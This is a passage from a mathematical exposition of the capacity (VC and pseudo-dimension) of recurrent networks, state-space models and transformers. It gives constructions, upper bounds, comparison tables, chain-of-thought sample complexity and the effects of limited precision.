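and at least about d · log₂(T/d). With d = 100 and no added constants, the network has 10,200 weights. At T = 10,000 its VC dimension lies between 600 and about 7,100. They also give a bound of order d log T on the pseudo-dimension of the real-valued outputs.

Their lower bound generalises the single-weight example. Each of the d hidden units multiplies its value by its own ratio aᵢ at every step, and the output is p(a₁) + … + p(a_d), where p is the polynomial whose coefficients are the input sequence. Each unit's ratio comes from a separate set of r candidates. An input sequence can make p zero at every candidate except those of one unit, so the output depends only on that unit. Choosing one of r candidates stores log₂ r labels. Since p must take prescribed values at d·r points,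 d·r can be at most about the sequence length T, which gives a total of d log₂(T/d) labels.

### Reading one digit per step

With non-linear units, capacity grows linearly with the sequence length T instead of logarithmically. Koiran and Sontag prove this in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks* with a form of bit extraction that uses time steps in place of layers.

Their network has n registers, which are hidden units with adjustable starting values w₁, …, wₙ. Each starting value holds q binary digits and counts as a weight. An input sequence is all zeros except for one entry, a whole number i between 1 and n, which arrives at some step j between 1 and q. The correct output is digit j of wᵢ. There are n·q such sequences, and the network can produce every labelling of them because the digits can be chosen freely.

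At each step, the content xᵢ of every register becomes 2xᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is its leading digit. This is the same update as in the feedforward network, and it moves the register on by one digit. A threshold unit then computes the leading digit of the result. Three further threshold units detect when the input equals i and yᵢ is 1, and an output unit then switches on and stays on.

Suppose there are two registers, with w₁ = 0.101 and w₂ = 0.011 in binary. The input 0, 2, 0 reaches register 2 when its second digit, 1, is in front, so the answer is yes. The input 2, 0, 0 reaches it one step earlier, when its first digit, 0, is in front, so the answer is no. Two more zeros at the end give the output unit time to respond, so T = q + 2.

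The network has 14n + 2 weights. With n = 100, that is 1,402 weights, and the network shatters 10,000 sequences when T = 102 and 100,000 when T = 1,002. A feedforward network needs more layers to read more digits, but this one reads them all with the same five weights per register. The capacity is therefore Ω(WT). The construction also works with ReLUs, because a pair of them computes a leading digit exactly and a single one copies a nonnegative number.

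The registers must hold T − 2 digits without error. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* (2023) shows that a little noise in the units reduces the growth from linear to logarithmic in T.

### What hidden size adds

Koiran and Sontag state their bound in terms of the number of weights, W, so it doesn't show directly how capacity depends on hidden size. Their network has d = 5n + 1 hidden units but only 14n + 2 weights, so nearly all of its d × d matrix is zero, and n starting values encode the labels. This gives a capacity of about dT/5.

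A fully connected network can do better by storing the digits in its weight matrix. The version below uses only ReLUs and starts from h(0) = 0.

1. The first entry of the sequence is a column number j, from 1 to J. One later entry is J + i, where i is a row number from 1 to I. All other entries are 0.
2. Units of the form max(0, x(t) − k), with k from 0 to J + I, turn the entries into markers. The combination max(0, x − j + 1) − 2·max(0, x − j) + max(0, x − j − 1) is 1 when x = j and 0 for every other whole number.
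3. When the marker for j comes on, each of I registers loads a number a(i, j), which the weights from the marker units encode. From then on it deletes one digit per step, as before.
4. When J + i arrives, one more unit adds its marker to the leading digit of register i and subtracts 1. The result is positive only if the digit is 1, and a last unit keeps it until the end.

The network stores J·I numbers with T − 2 digits each and needs J + 5I + 2 hidden units. With d = 100 hidden units, J = 48 and I = 10 give 480 numbers, so at T = 100 the network shatters 47,040 sequences. For large d, the number of shattered sequences is about d²T/20. Doubling the hidden size therefore lets the network shatter about four times as many sequences, and doubling the sequence length about twice as many.

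### Counting regions when all steps share their weights

The matching upper bound comes from unfolding the recurrent network over time. A ReLU recurrent network run for T steps is the same as a T-layer feedforward network whose layers share their weights, so region counting applies with a small change.

For m sequences, the d hidden units compute m·d expressions at step t, and within a region these are polynomials of degree t in the W weights. By Warren's theorem, step t multiplies the number of regions by at most

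2 · (2e·t·m·d / W)^W.

The output adds one more factor of the same kind. The product of the T + 1 factors must reach 2ᵐ for shattering, and taking logarithms gives

m ≤ (about) WT · log₂(2e·m·d·T / W).

The pseudo-dimension is therefore O(WT log(WT)). The exponent is W at every step because all steps share the same weights. If each step had its own weights, the unrolled network would have WT weights in T layers, and the general ReLU bound would be of order WT² log(WT), which is larger by a factor of T.

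Kohler and Krzyżak (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of a deep recurrent neural network estimate*, make the same argument for recurrent networks with several layers per step. They unfold the network, count each shared weight once and apply the ReLU bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The resulting bound is small enough for them to prove that, when the true function is a smooth recursion over a window of past inputs, the error of least-squares regression shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the length of the window.

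The depth of the unfolded network depends on how its layers are connected. In Kohler and Krzyżak's design, the last layer feeds back into the first, so a signal passes through every layer at each time step and the depth is T times the number of layers. In the usual stack of L recurrent layers, each layer feeds itself and the one above, so the longest chain of units has T + L − 1 members. Region counting along such chains gives a bound of O(W(T + L) log(WT)).

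A capacity bound can easily lose the saving from shared weights. Jiao, Wang and Yan (2024), in *Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression*, show that an L-layer recurrent network of hidden size d fits inside a feedforward network of width (2T − 1)d and depth TL. They then apply the bound for general feedforward networks of that shape and treat T as a constant. With the dependence on T written out, their bound grows like T⁴, because it covers networks whose layers have separate weights and whose width includes room for storing all the inputs. This growth doesn't matter for their purpose, which is a convergence rate at fixed T.

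### The explicit bound of Akpinar and colleagues

Akpinar and colleagues give the pseudo-dimension of a one-layer ReLU recurrent network an explicit upper bound, with every constant filled in. They count arithmetic operations, following Goldberg and Jerrum. A step of the network takes 2d² + 4d operations: 2d² − d for the matrix product, d for the new input and 4d for the additions and the maximum. The output takes 2d more and the comparison with a threshold 5. With two weights added for the comparison, Goldberg and Jerrum's formula gives

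Pdim ≤ 2(d² + 3d + 3) · (2T(2d² + 4d) + 4d + 10 + log₂ 8e).

The leading term, 8d⁴T, grows linearly in T, as it should, but as the fourth power of d, whereas region counting gives d² times a logarithmic factor. The operation count contributes one factor of d² for the weights and another for the multiplications at each step, even though the degree of the polynomials rises by only one per step.

The table compares the three figures at T = 100. The values in the region-counting column come from solving the inequality with all its factors, rather than from the rounded formula above.

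| Hidden size | Weights | Sequences that the ReLU construction shatters | Upper bound from region counting | Upper bound of Akpinar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,121 | 4,410 | 2.7 million | 978 million |
| 64 | 4,289 | 18,816 | 10.8 million | 14.5 billion |

When the hidden size doubles, the lower bound from the construction and the upper bound from region counting both grow by a factor of about 4, while the bound of Akpinar and colleagues grows by a factor of 14.8. The larger factor reflects the method of proof. The true capacity cannot keep growing that fast, because it lies between two bounds that both grow roughly like d². Comparing hidden sizes by the ratio of two loose bounds can therefore give the wrong answer even when each bound is correct.

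Akpinar and colleagues' experiments used hidden sizes from 256 to 1,024 on sequences of up to 324 entries. At d = 256 and T = 324, their formula gives about 11 trillion, while region counting gives about 660 million.

The analysis also covers networks with several recurrent layers in an unusual arrangement. Each higher layer takes as input the final hidden state of the layer below, one number at a time, so it runs for d steps instead of T. The bound on the number of examples grows at most with the square of the number of layers.

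### Threshold units and finite inputs

A recurrent network of threshold units is far more limited because its hidden state is a list of d zeros and ones, which has only 2ᵈ possible values. If the inputs also come from a finite set of K values, a table with K·2ᵈ rows describes everything the network can do. Each row gives the next state for one combination of state and input.

Two settings of the weights with the same table give the same output on every sequence, whatever its length, so Koiran and Sontag count tables instead of regions. A threshold unit with w weights can respond to N different inputs in at most about Nʷ ways. Multiplying over all units gives at most (K·2ᵈ)^W tables. A class with 2ˢ functions cannot shatter more than s inputs, so the VC dimension is at most about W(d + log₂ K), regardless of sequence length.

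For d = 32 and 19 possible input values, this is about 40,500. The ReLU construction above, with J = 15 and I = 3, has the same hidden size and uses exactly 19 input values, the whole numbers from 0 to 18. It shatters 45(T − 2) sequences, which exceeds 40,500 when T is a little over 900. This number can keep growing with T because a real-valued register distinguishes infinitely many states.

With arbitrary real inputs, the bound again depends on the sequence length, but only logarithmically. Since m sequences of length T can contain mT different input values, K becomes mT and the bound is O(Wd + W log(WT)). Koiran and Sontag show that capacity can indeed grow with the logarithm of the length. In their example, the entry at step t is 2t plus a bit (0 or 1), so its value identifies the step. A unit that compares its input with a stored threshold can pick out a single step, and choosing one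 of L steps stores log₂ L labels. With 802 weights and 102,402 steps, this network shatters 1,000 sequences. Digit reading with linear and threshold units would shatter about 5.8 million sequences of that length with 800 weights.

For very long sequences, the capacity of a threshold network is Θ(W log T). Koiran and Sontag point out that this result requires T to be exponentially larger than W, and they leave open what happens when T is only a power of W.

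### Polynomials, higher degrees and sigmoids

If the activation is a fixed polynomial, such as z², there are no on-off switches to create separate regions, so the output is a single polynomial in the weights. Its degree roughly doubles at each step and is of order 2ᵀ after T steps. The logarithm of the degree is then of order T, so Warren's theorem bounds the pseudo-dimension by O(WT), where W is the number of weights.

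Koiran and Sontag prove that this bound is tight. A polynomial network cannot cut off digits, so they use the map x → 4x(1 − x). For any finite list of zeros and ones, some starting value gives a sequence that is below ½ at each zero and above ½ at each one. Starting from 0.2, the sequence is 0.2, 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, which encodes 0, 1, 1, 0. A register with this update therefore produces one freely chosen label per step, as a digit reader does.

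The table below leaves out constant factors and assumes a single recurrent layer that reads one number per step. Koiran and Sontag's results are for yes/no outputs, but they also apply to pseudo-dimension if the network is given two extra weights.

| Hidden units | Largest capacity proved | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log(T/d) | d log T |
| Threshold, real inputs | W log(T/W) | Wd + W log(WT) |
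| ReLU | WT | WT log(WT) |
| Polynomial, such as z² | WT | WT |
| Piecewise polynomial of degree 2 or more, such as max(0, z)² | WT | the smaller of W²T and WT² + WT log(WT) |
| Sigmoid | WT | (WdT)², at most W⁴T² |

Koiran and Sontag proved an upper bound of O(W²T) for all piecewise polynomial activations by counting operations, and asked whether the gap to WT could be closed. For ReLUs, region counting closes it up to a logarithmic factor. The gap remains open for pieces of higher degree. Their degree can double at each time step, as it can at each layer of a feedforward network, and this produces a WT² term in the region-counting bound. Operation counting gives the better bound when T is larger than W, and region counting does when T is smaller. No known construction reaches either bound.

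The gap between the upper and lower bounds is much wider for sigmoids. Unfolding the recurrent network gives a feedforward network with dT sigmoid units but still only W distinct weights. Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem permits shared weights, so their bound of (weights × units)² becomes (WdT)². In a fully connected network W is about d², so the bound is of order d⁶T². At d = 32 and T = 100 it is about 13 trillion, compared with 2.7 million for ReLUs. The best proven lower bound is of order WT, and it comes from sigmoids that imitate the digit-reading network.

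Koiran and Sontag thought a tight bound for sigmoids was too much to ask for, since the feedforward case is also open, and proposed replacing T² with T as a first goal. In 2023, *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning* still gave W⁴T² as the upper bound and called linear growth in T the gold standard. The excess probably comes from Khovanskii's theorem, as it does for feedforward networks, but no one has proved the smaller bound for sigmoid recurrent networks.

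### Gated networks

The recurrent networks in wide use are usually more complex than these. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second list of d numbers, its cell state, and controls it with gates, which are sigmoid units whose outputs multiply other numbers. One gate sets how much of the old cell state to keep, another how much new information to add, and a third how much to pass on as the hidden state. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two gates and no separate cell state.

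Gates add weights to a recurrent layer. With hidden size d and p inputs per step, an LSTM layer has 4d(d + p + 1) weights and a GRU layer has 3d(d + p + 2), according to *A comparative study of different machine learning methods for dissipative quantum dynamics* (2022). With d = 100 and p = 1, these are 40,800 and 30,900, whereas a plain recurrent layer has 10,200. An LSTM with the same number of weights as a plain network therefore has about half the hidden size.

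The capacity of GRUs and LSTMs is also at least of order d²T, because both can imitate the digit-reading network. Large constants in the gates can hold each gate arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. With its gates fixed this way, a GRU is a plain recurrent network with tanh activation, and an LSTM is one that applies tanh twice.

Karpinski and Macintyre's general theorem allows products between units, so the upper bound for an LSTM differs from that for a plain recurrent network only through the number of exponentials. An LSTM evaluates five S-shaped functions per hidden unit at each step, while a plain network evaluates one. The bound is therefore 25 times larger for the same W, but it still grows as (WdT)².

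Some LSTM and GRU implementations replace the S-shaped functions with piecewise linear ones, but their capacity bound is still larger than that of ReLU networks because each gate multiplies one polynomial in the weights by another. The degree can triple at each time step in both architectures. Region counting then gives an upper bound of O(WT² + WT log(WT)), the same as for activations of degree 2, and operation counting gives O(W²T). It is unknown whether gating raises capacity beyond order WT, because neither bound rules it out and the constructions that reach WT do not need the gates.

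### State-space models

A state-space model returns to linear recurrences. Each of its L layers runs

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·z(t)

along the sequence with no activation function, and then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately. Dooley and colleagues report that Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) simulated recurrent networks and state-space models by feedforward networks, and proved in this way that some tasks are beyond them.

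If the feed-forward parts use ReLUs, a short region-counting argument bounds the capacity. The linear recurrence has no breakpoints, so it creates no regions. It raises the degree of the polynomials by at most T per layer, and the bound depends only on the logarithm of the degree. The ReLUs create regions once per layer, not once per step. Each layer has T positions, which multiplies the number of expressions by T, but this factor also appears only inside the logarithm. The exponents add up to about WL, so the pseudo-dimension is O(WL log(WT)).

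This bound grows only logarithmically with T, and it has the number of layers as a factor where the bound for a ReLU recurrent network has T. It has the same form as the bound that Yang and colleagues prove for transformers with hard attention. The bound requires A to be the same at every step. Some state-space models compute A from the current input through an exponential, so the output again contains an exponential at every position. For these models the polynomial argument fails, and Khovanskii's theorem gives a bound that grows like a power of T.

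## How large is the pseudo-dimension of a transformer?

A transformer's pseudo-dimension depends mainly on how it computes attention. For hard attention, the upper and lower bounds nearly match, and capacity grows only logarithmically with the sequence length T. For softmax attention with a fixed number of weights, the bounds allow growth anywhere from log T to T⁴. Most of the proofs are for VC dimension, but they extend to pseudo-dimension by a standard argument.

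### Counting comparisons between positions

Region counting works for a transformer much as it does for a state-space model. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so the proof needs only a fixed number of rounds of counting per layer. Attention adds one new kind of decision. With hard attention, position i takes its information from the position j with the highest score s(i, j), and the choice of j depends on the signs of the differences s(i, j) − s(i, j′).

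Suppose the choices in all earlier layers are fixed. Then every score is a polynomial in the weights, and so is the difference between any two scores. The signs of these differences determine the ranking of the positions. Attention outputs the value from the highest-scoring position, or the average of the values if several positions tie. This output is again polynomial in the weights, so the count can continue with the ReLUs of the feed-forward part and then with the next layer.

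With a mask, position i compares all pairs among the positions up to i. Each head (one set of attention matrices, of which a layer may have several) therefore makes (T + 1)T(T − 1)/6 comparisons over the whole sequence, or about 179 million at T = 1,025. Yang and colleagues note that a model with W weights has at most order W heads, so m sequences produce at most order mWT³ comparisons per layer. In the bound from Warren's theorem, the number of polynomials is raised to the power W, and taking logarithms turns T³ into 3 log T. With L layers, the VC dimension is O(WL log(TW)). In a transformer, a longer sequence only adds polynomials to the existing rounds of counting, whereas in a recurrent network it adds rounds.

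A transformer with four layers, one head and d = 64 has 82,497 weights if the vectors for symbols and positions are fixed. For sequences of 1,025 tokens, solving the inequality with all its factors gives a pseudo-dimension of at most about 13 million. For sequences ten times as long, the bound rises by 17 per cent, to about 15.5 million. The same increase in length multiplies the region-counting bound for a ReLU recurrent network by more than ten.

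The proof covers any fixed choice of position vectors, any rule for breaking ties and the usual residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. It does not cover layer normalisation. Many recent transformers replace the ReLU with a gated version, which multiplies one number by the positive part of another. The polynomial degree can then grow exponentially with depth, and Yang and colleagues' bound gains another factor of L.

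### Looking up labels in the context

The matching lower bound uses attention to look up labels that the input sequence itself lists. The smallest version has one layer and one adjustable weight, s. The position vectors contain the numbers t and t², and the tokens are zeros and ones. Take three sequences whose first eight tokens are as follows, with a ninth token at the end where the model gives its answer:

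| Position t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The eight columns are the eight possible ways to label three sequences. The last position gives position t the score 2st − t², which is highest when t is the whole number nearest to s. With s = 5, positions 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so attention picks position 5 and returns the token there, which is 1, 0 and 1 for the three sequences. Setting s to another whole number from 0 to 7 produces another column, so this one weight shatters the three sequences.

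A lookup among T − 1 positions can choose between T − 1 columns, which is enough for log₂(T − 1) labels, rounded down. At T = 1,025 that is ten labels per lookup. Yang and colleagues repeat the lookup in every layer by storing a list of L addresses in a single weight. The model starts with the number

r = s₁ + s₂/(2T) + s₃/(2T)² + …

The terms after s₁ add up to less than ½, so the first lookup finds position s₁. The feed-forward part then subtracts s₁ and multiplies by 2T, making s₂ the leading term. For T = 9 and the addresses 5 and 2, r starts at 5 + 2/18, or about 5.11. The lookup finds position 5, and the feed-forward part passes (5 + 2/18 − 5) × 18 = 2 to the next layer.

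Each input sequence specifies which of n stored weights to use, which layer's lookup to use and which row of the table to read. There are n · L · log₂(T − 1) such sequences, and the model can produce every labelling of them. For example, 1,000 stored weights, 12 layers and T = 1,025 give 120,000 sequences. The rest of the network needs only a fixed number of weights per layer, so the pseudo-dimension is Ω(WL log T).

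This is bit extraction, except that the positions of the input sequence replace the intervals that a ReLU network has to check with extra weights. Reading ten digits therefore takes no more weights than reading one.

A transformer can also ignore all positions but the last and act as an ordinary ReLU network, whose capacity is Ω(WL log(W/L)). The larger of the two architectures' capacities is Ω(WL log(TW/L)), which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor unless L is nearly as large as W and T is small. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work had shown only that capacity grows at least like log T when the number of weights is fixed. That left open a bound of the form WL log W + log T, in which sequence length would hardly matter. The lookup construction rules this out because log T multiplies WL in its lower bound.

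As with ReLU networks, the lower bound holds for a witness architecture, here one with nearly all its weights in the first layer.

### Sequences of unlimited length

A transformer's VC dimension can grow without bound as the sequence length T increases, even though its number of weights does not depend on T. In the lookup table, for any number B of labels, a sequence length of 2ᴮ + 1 is enough for the single weight s to shatter B sequences. This small causal transformer (one with a mask) therefore has infinite VC dimension over sequences of all lengths, and no finite number of examples guarantees learning under every distribution.

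The same is true of the one-weight linear recurrent network, but not of a recurrent network of threshold units whose inputs come from a finite set. The transformer above also takes only zeros and ones as input, but its position vectors contain ever larger numbers, and the lookup can distinguish all of them.

Any limit on length makes the VC dimension finite again, and the limit can be large. Raising it from 1,025 to 1,048,577 tokens increases the number of labels per lookup only from 10 to 20.

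Each lookup has a single best position, so with large enough scores softmax attention gives the same answers as hard attention on any finite set of sequences. The lower bound Ω(WL log(TW/L)) therefore also holds for softmax transformers.

### Why softmax attention resists the proof

The upper bound cannot be proved in the same way, because the shares α(i, j) are ratios of exponentials. As with sigmoids, no finite list of choices turns the output into a polynomial, so Warren's theorem does not apply.

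Khovanskii's theorem, which handles exponentials, gives a bound that grows much faster with the sequence length T than the bound from Warren's theorem. The logarithm of Khovanskii's bound grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Attention computes about T² exponentials, so the logarithm grows like T⁴, whereas T³ comparisons add only a multiple of log T to the logarithm of Warren's bound.

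Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, apply a ready-made theorem of this kind from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook. If a program with W weights takes t steps, of which at most q evaluate an exponential, its VC dimension is at most

(W(q + 1))² + 11W(q + 1) · (t + log₂(9W(q + 1))).

A transformer with H heads per layer evaluates at most LHT² exponentials, so the leading term of the bound is W²L²H²T⁴. With softmax attention and a mask, the four-layer example evaluates about 2.1 million exponentials for a sequence of 1,025 tokens. This gives a bound of about 3 × 10²², compared with 13 million for hard attention. Making the sequences ten times as long multiplies the softmax bound by 10,000.

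The loose bound also weakens guarantees about learning. Jiao and colleagues study regression with T held constant, so only the bound's growth with W matters. It grows like W², while the pseudo-dimension of ReLU networks of fixed depth grows like W, up to a logarithm. Let D be the number of values in one input sequence, and suppose the target function has smoothness γ, where γ = 1 means that its slope is bounded. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their guaranteed squared error shrinks like m^(−γ/(γ+D)), while the best possible rate is m^(−2γ/(2γ+D)). With γ = 1 and D = 10, cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 10¹¹ times as many examples under the guarantee and 10⁶ times as many at the best rate. Jiao and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the loose capacity bound and leave the improvement as an open problem.

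Better bounds for softmax transformers are hard to prove partly because these transformers can contain sigmoid networks. A softmax over two positions with scores z and 0 gives the first a share of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is the sigmoid of z. A much better bound in terms of W would therefore also improve the W⁴ bound for sigmoid networks, which has not been improved since the 1990s.

That argument does not explain the growth with T. No construction with a fixed number of trained weights has shown that softmax attention has more capacity than hard attention, and the T⁴ may come entirely from Khovanskii's theorem.

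Dooley and colleagues prove the O(T⁴) bound for a fixed architecture that includes layer normalisation, whose square roots are not among the operations that the textbook theorem allows. They first remove the ReLUs by writing out every combination of on and off as a separate case. The number of cases is exponential in T, but only its logarithm enters the bound. They then give each score, each attention share and each square root a variable of its own. An equation such as

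α(i, j) · Σ exp s(i, j′) = exp s(i, j)

replaces each division. This adds about T² variables and equations, and the arguments of the exponentials are now plain variables, as Khovanskii's theorem requires.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, use model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to prove that softmax transformers with ReLUs or the smooth alternatives GELU and SiLU have finite pseudo-dimension, however large the weights and inputs. They need only this finiteness to show that a large enough transformer, trained on enough data, comes arbitrarily close to the best possible predictor for their regression tasks. Their argument does not show how much data is enough.

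### The lower bound of order T

Dooley and colleagues compare their O(T⁴) bound with a lower bound of Ω(T), but the two describe different classes of functions. In the lower bound, only the position vectors change between labellings, while the matrices Q, K and V, the feed-forward weights and the output weights stay fixed.

Their transformer reads T zeros and ones and computes a symmetric function, one that depends only on how many ones there are. One coordinate of the position vector at position k stores the answer for sequences with k ones, as 1 or −1. The fixed part of the network counts the ones and reads this coordinate at the position equal to the count. If we take one sequence for each count from 1 to T, we can choose position vectors that give these T sequences any labelling.

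The class therefore has T adjustable numbers and shatters T sequences. This gives a lower bound of order T for transformers that train a separate vector for each position, as Jiao and colleagues' model does. In such models W grows with T, so the leading term W²L²H²T⁴ grows like T⁶. If the position vectors are fixed in advance, the lower bound of order T does not apply, and the best remaining lower bound comes from the lookup construction.

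With hidden size, depth and number of heads fixed, the growth with sequence length is as follows:

| Attention | Position vectors | Largest growth proved | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Fixed | log T | log T |
| Softmax | Fixed | log T | T⁴ |
| Softmax | Trained separately for each position | T | T⁶ |

The upper bounds also imply that a fixed transformer architecture cannot compute some functions. With six symbols instead of two, a symmetric function assigns an answer to every combination of six counts that add up to T. There are (T + 5)(T + 4)(T + 3)(T + 2)(T + 1)/120 combinations, or about 96.6 million for T = 100, and the class of all symmetric functions shatters a set containing one sequence for each combination. This number grows like T⁵, while the capacity of a fixed softmax architecture with given position vectors grows at most like T⁴, so for long enough sequences there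 are symmetric functions that no setting of the weights computes. Dooley and colleagues' result is the first of its kind for transformers with several softmax layers and exact real arithmetic. By the textbook bound, however, the argument applies to the four-layer example only when sequences have more than three trillion symbols.

These bounds give very different learning guarantees for softmax and hard attention. According to Dooley and colleagues, the gap between training error and true error is at most of order T²/√m for softmax attention and √(log T / m) for hard attention, up to logarithmic factors. The softmax guarantee stays the same when T doubles only if m grows by a factor of 16.

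### Models that write out their reasoning

Language models often generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Suppose a model reads T tokens and then generates T′ more, one at a time, using all the tokens before each one. Only the last token counts as the answer. The training data are m inputs, each with the complete chain that one unknown model in the class generated from it.

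The usual training method is teacher forcing, in which the model learns to predict each token of the chain from the correct tokens before it. In the idealised version that Yang and colleagues analyse, the learner picks any model that reproduces every token of every training chain. This requirement seems stricter than necessary, because a model may reach the right answer through a different chain, and the test checks only the answer.

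Yang and colleagues use two dimensions to find out whether another method could do better with the same data.

- The trace-shattering dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs with this property: each input has one reference chain, and for every subset of the inputs, some model reproduces the reference chains on that subset and departs from them somewhere on every other input. It is the graph dimension with a whole chain as the label.
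- The answer-shattering dimension is the size of the largest set on which models can give every pattern of two possible answers while generating exactly the same chain before the answer.

The answer-shattering dimension is at most the trace-shattering dimension. If the trace-shattering dimension is D, teacher forcing reaches an error of ε with probability 1 − δ after at most order (D log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. If the answer-shattering dimension is A, then for any learner given fewer than A/(32ε) examples, there is a target model on which its error is at least ε with probability at least 1/6.

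The proof of the lower bound uses a distribution that gives one input of an answer-shattered set probability 1 − 4ε and divides the remaining 4ε among the others. A small sample misses most of these rare inputs. The chains for the sampled inputs don't depend on the answers to the missing ones, so the learner can only guess those answers and gets about half of them wrong.

For transformers with hard attention, the two dimensions are nearly equal. With a vocabulary of N tokens, the trace-shattering dimension is O(WL log((T + T′)WLN)). This bound depends only logarithmically on the chain length T′ because region counting depends on the logarithm of the number of contexts. Each training chain consists of T′ separate predictions, so m chains give mT′ contexts. The earlier general method would have added another factor of log T′.

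The lower bound reuses the lookup table, but now the model writes the table itself. The input is a short binary number i. The model first counts down from i − 1 to 0, so the position where the countdown ends depends on i. It then writes out all B-digit binary numbers in order, which are the same for every input. At the last step, a weight s that had no effect until then selects row s, and the answer is the i-th digit of that row. To shatter ten inputs, the model writes 1,024 rows of ten digits and a separator, or 11,264 tokens. Repeating the lookup across layers and stored weights shatters on the order of WL log(T + T′) inputs.

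For these transformers, teacher forcing thus has the best worst-case sample complexity of any method that learns from the chains, up to constants and the usual log(1/ε) factor.

Individual tasks can be much easier to learn. If the model wrote its address s into the chain, a single example would reveal all the other answers, and the trace-shattering dimension of the class that varies only s would be 1. Without the chains, the capacity of the same class would be of order log T. Yang and colleagues leave open how many examples a learner needs when it sees only the answers, and whether teacher forcing is optimal for classes other than transformers. Their analysis covers the number of examples needed, but not the computing time needed to find a model that fits them.

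### Measuring a single trained model

Every capacity so far belongs to a class of models with adjustable weights. A trained model's weights are fixed, but part of its input can play the role of adjustable weights. Kozachinskiy and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to define the split VC dimension of a model. They divide the T input positions into two groups. Each way of filling the first group gives a function of the second, and together these functions form a class with a VC dimension. The split VC dimension is the largest such value over all divisions.

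For example, suppose the input is a list of T − 1 bits followed by a number k, and the correct output is the k-th bit. We treat the bits as the weights and k as the input. Every labelling of the numbers 1 to T − 1 is a possible list of bits, so any model that solves this task has a split VC dimension of at least T − 1.

A recurrent network fails this test once the list is long enough. When k arrives, everything the network has read is in the d numbers of its hidden state, and these now act as the only adjustable weights. For a ReLU network that must answer immediately, region counting allows it to shatter n values of k only if

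n ≤ 2 + d · log₂(2en) + d · log₂(2en/d).

With d = 100, the inequality fails once n exceeds about 2,000. Such a network cannot look up a bit in a longer list, even if its hidden state has unlimited precision and encodes the entire list, because it has too few steps to read out the digits. Each extra step between the question and the answer adds another term to the inequality, so the maximum list length grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

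The same argument limits a state-space model, which carries forward d numbers per layer. In 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved limits for both kinds of network, and these also cover two restricted kinds of transformer: those with linear attention, which omits the exponentials, and those with a single softmax layer.

Even so, Dooley and colleagues solve the lookup task with a single softmax layer. The last position, which contains k, scores position j in proportion to 2kj − j², as in the lookup table, and a large enough multiplier makes the k-th bit determine the output. A trained transformer can therefore have a split VC dimension of at least T − 1. This is consistent with Kozachinskiy and colleagues' 2025 proof that one-layer transformers fail the task, because in their version the model answers at an extra blank position after k. That position must attend to k before it can attend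 to the k-th bit, and a single layer allows only one round of attention.

Dooley and colleagues show that the split VC dimension of softmax transformers of any depth is O(T⁶). If the contents of p positions act as weights, the number of exponentials in Khovanskii's theorem rises from order T² to order pT², and the VC dimension is O(p²T⁴). The O(T⁶) bound follows because p is at most T.

That is too weak to rule out any task with a finite alphabet. With N symbols there are only Nᵀ possible inputs of length T, so the split VC dimension of any task is at most T log₂ N. Strong limits for such tasks would also be very hard to prove. Dooley and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation by Chen, Peng and Wu, which implies that proving a strong enough limit on transformers would be a breakthrough in the theory of Boolean circuits.

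The bound does limit what a transformer can compute when inputs are real numbers. Suppose one position contains a real number x between 0 and 1 and the other positions specify which binary digit of x to return. If the model can return any of the first ℓ digits, its split VC dimension is at least ℓ, because x can be chosen so that its first ℓ digits match any list of ℓ labels. With p = 1 the upper bound is O(T⁴), so if ℓ grows faster than T⁴, no fixed softmax transformer can return each of the first ℓ digits correctly for long sequences.

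Fixing the digit in advance does not help. The values of x between 0 and 1 whose b-th binary digit is 1 form 2^(b−1) separate intervals. Dooley and colleagues show that the values of x for which a given transformer outputs yes form at most 2^(O(T⁴)) intervals, so it can compute the b-th digit only if b grows no faster than T⁴. A softmax transformer can therefore use only a limited number of digits of a real input, however precise its arithmetic.

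## What changes when precision is limited, noise is present or weights are bounded?

When the number of weights is fixed, every known construction whose capacity grows with sequence length or depth achieves this by storing more digits in each weight. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, and this alone bounds capacity regardless of sequence length.

### A fixed number of digits

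If each of a network's W weights is stored in b bits, the weights have 2^(bW) possible settings, so the architecture can compute at most 2^(bW) functions. Pseudo-shattering n inputs means realizing all 2ⁿ patterns of outputs above and below a set of thresholds, and each pattern needs a different function. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most bW, whatever the architecture, activation function or sequence length.

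A recurrent network with hidden size 128 that reads 128 numbers per step has 2·128² + 2·128 + 1 = 33,025 weights. With 16-bit weights, it can pseudo-shatter at most 16 · 33,025 = 528,400 sequences. With exact weights, the digit-reading ReLU network of the same hidden size shatters 793(T − 2) sequences, which exceeds this limit from T = 669 onwards. With 16-bit weights, its stored numbers run out of digits after about 16 steps, so the number of sequences it shatters stops growing at about 12,700.

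The table below applies the limit to the two earlier examples, the feedforward network with 9,901 weights and the four-layer transformer with 82,497 weights that reads 1,025 tokens.

| Network | Upper bound with exact weights | Upper bound with 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, ReLU | 496,000 | 158,416 |
| Feedforward, sigmoid | 4.8 trillion | 158,416 |
| Transformer, hard attention | 13 million | 1,319,952 |
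| Transformer, softmax attention | 3 × 10²² | 1,319,952 |

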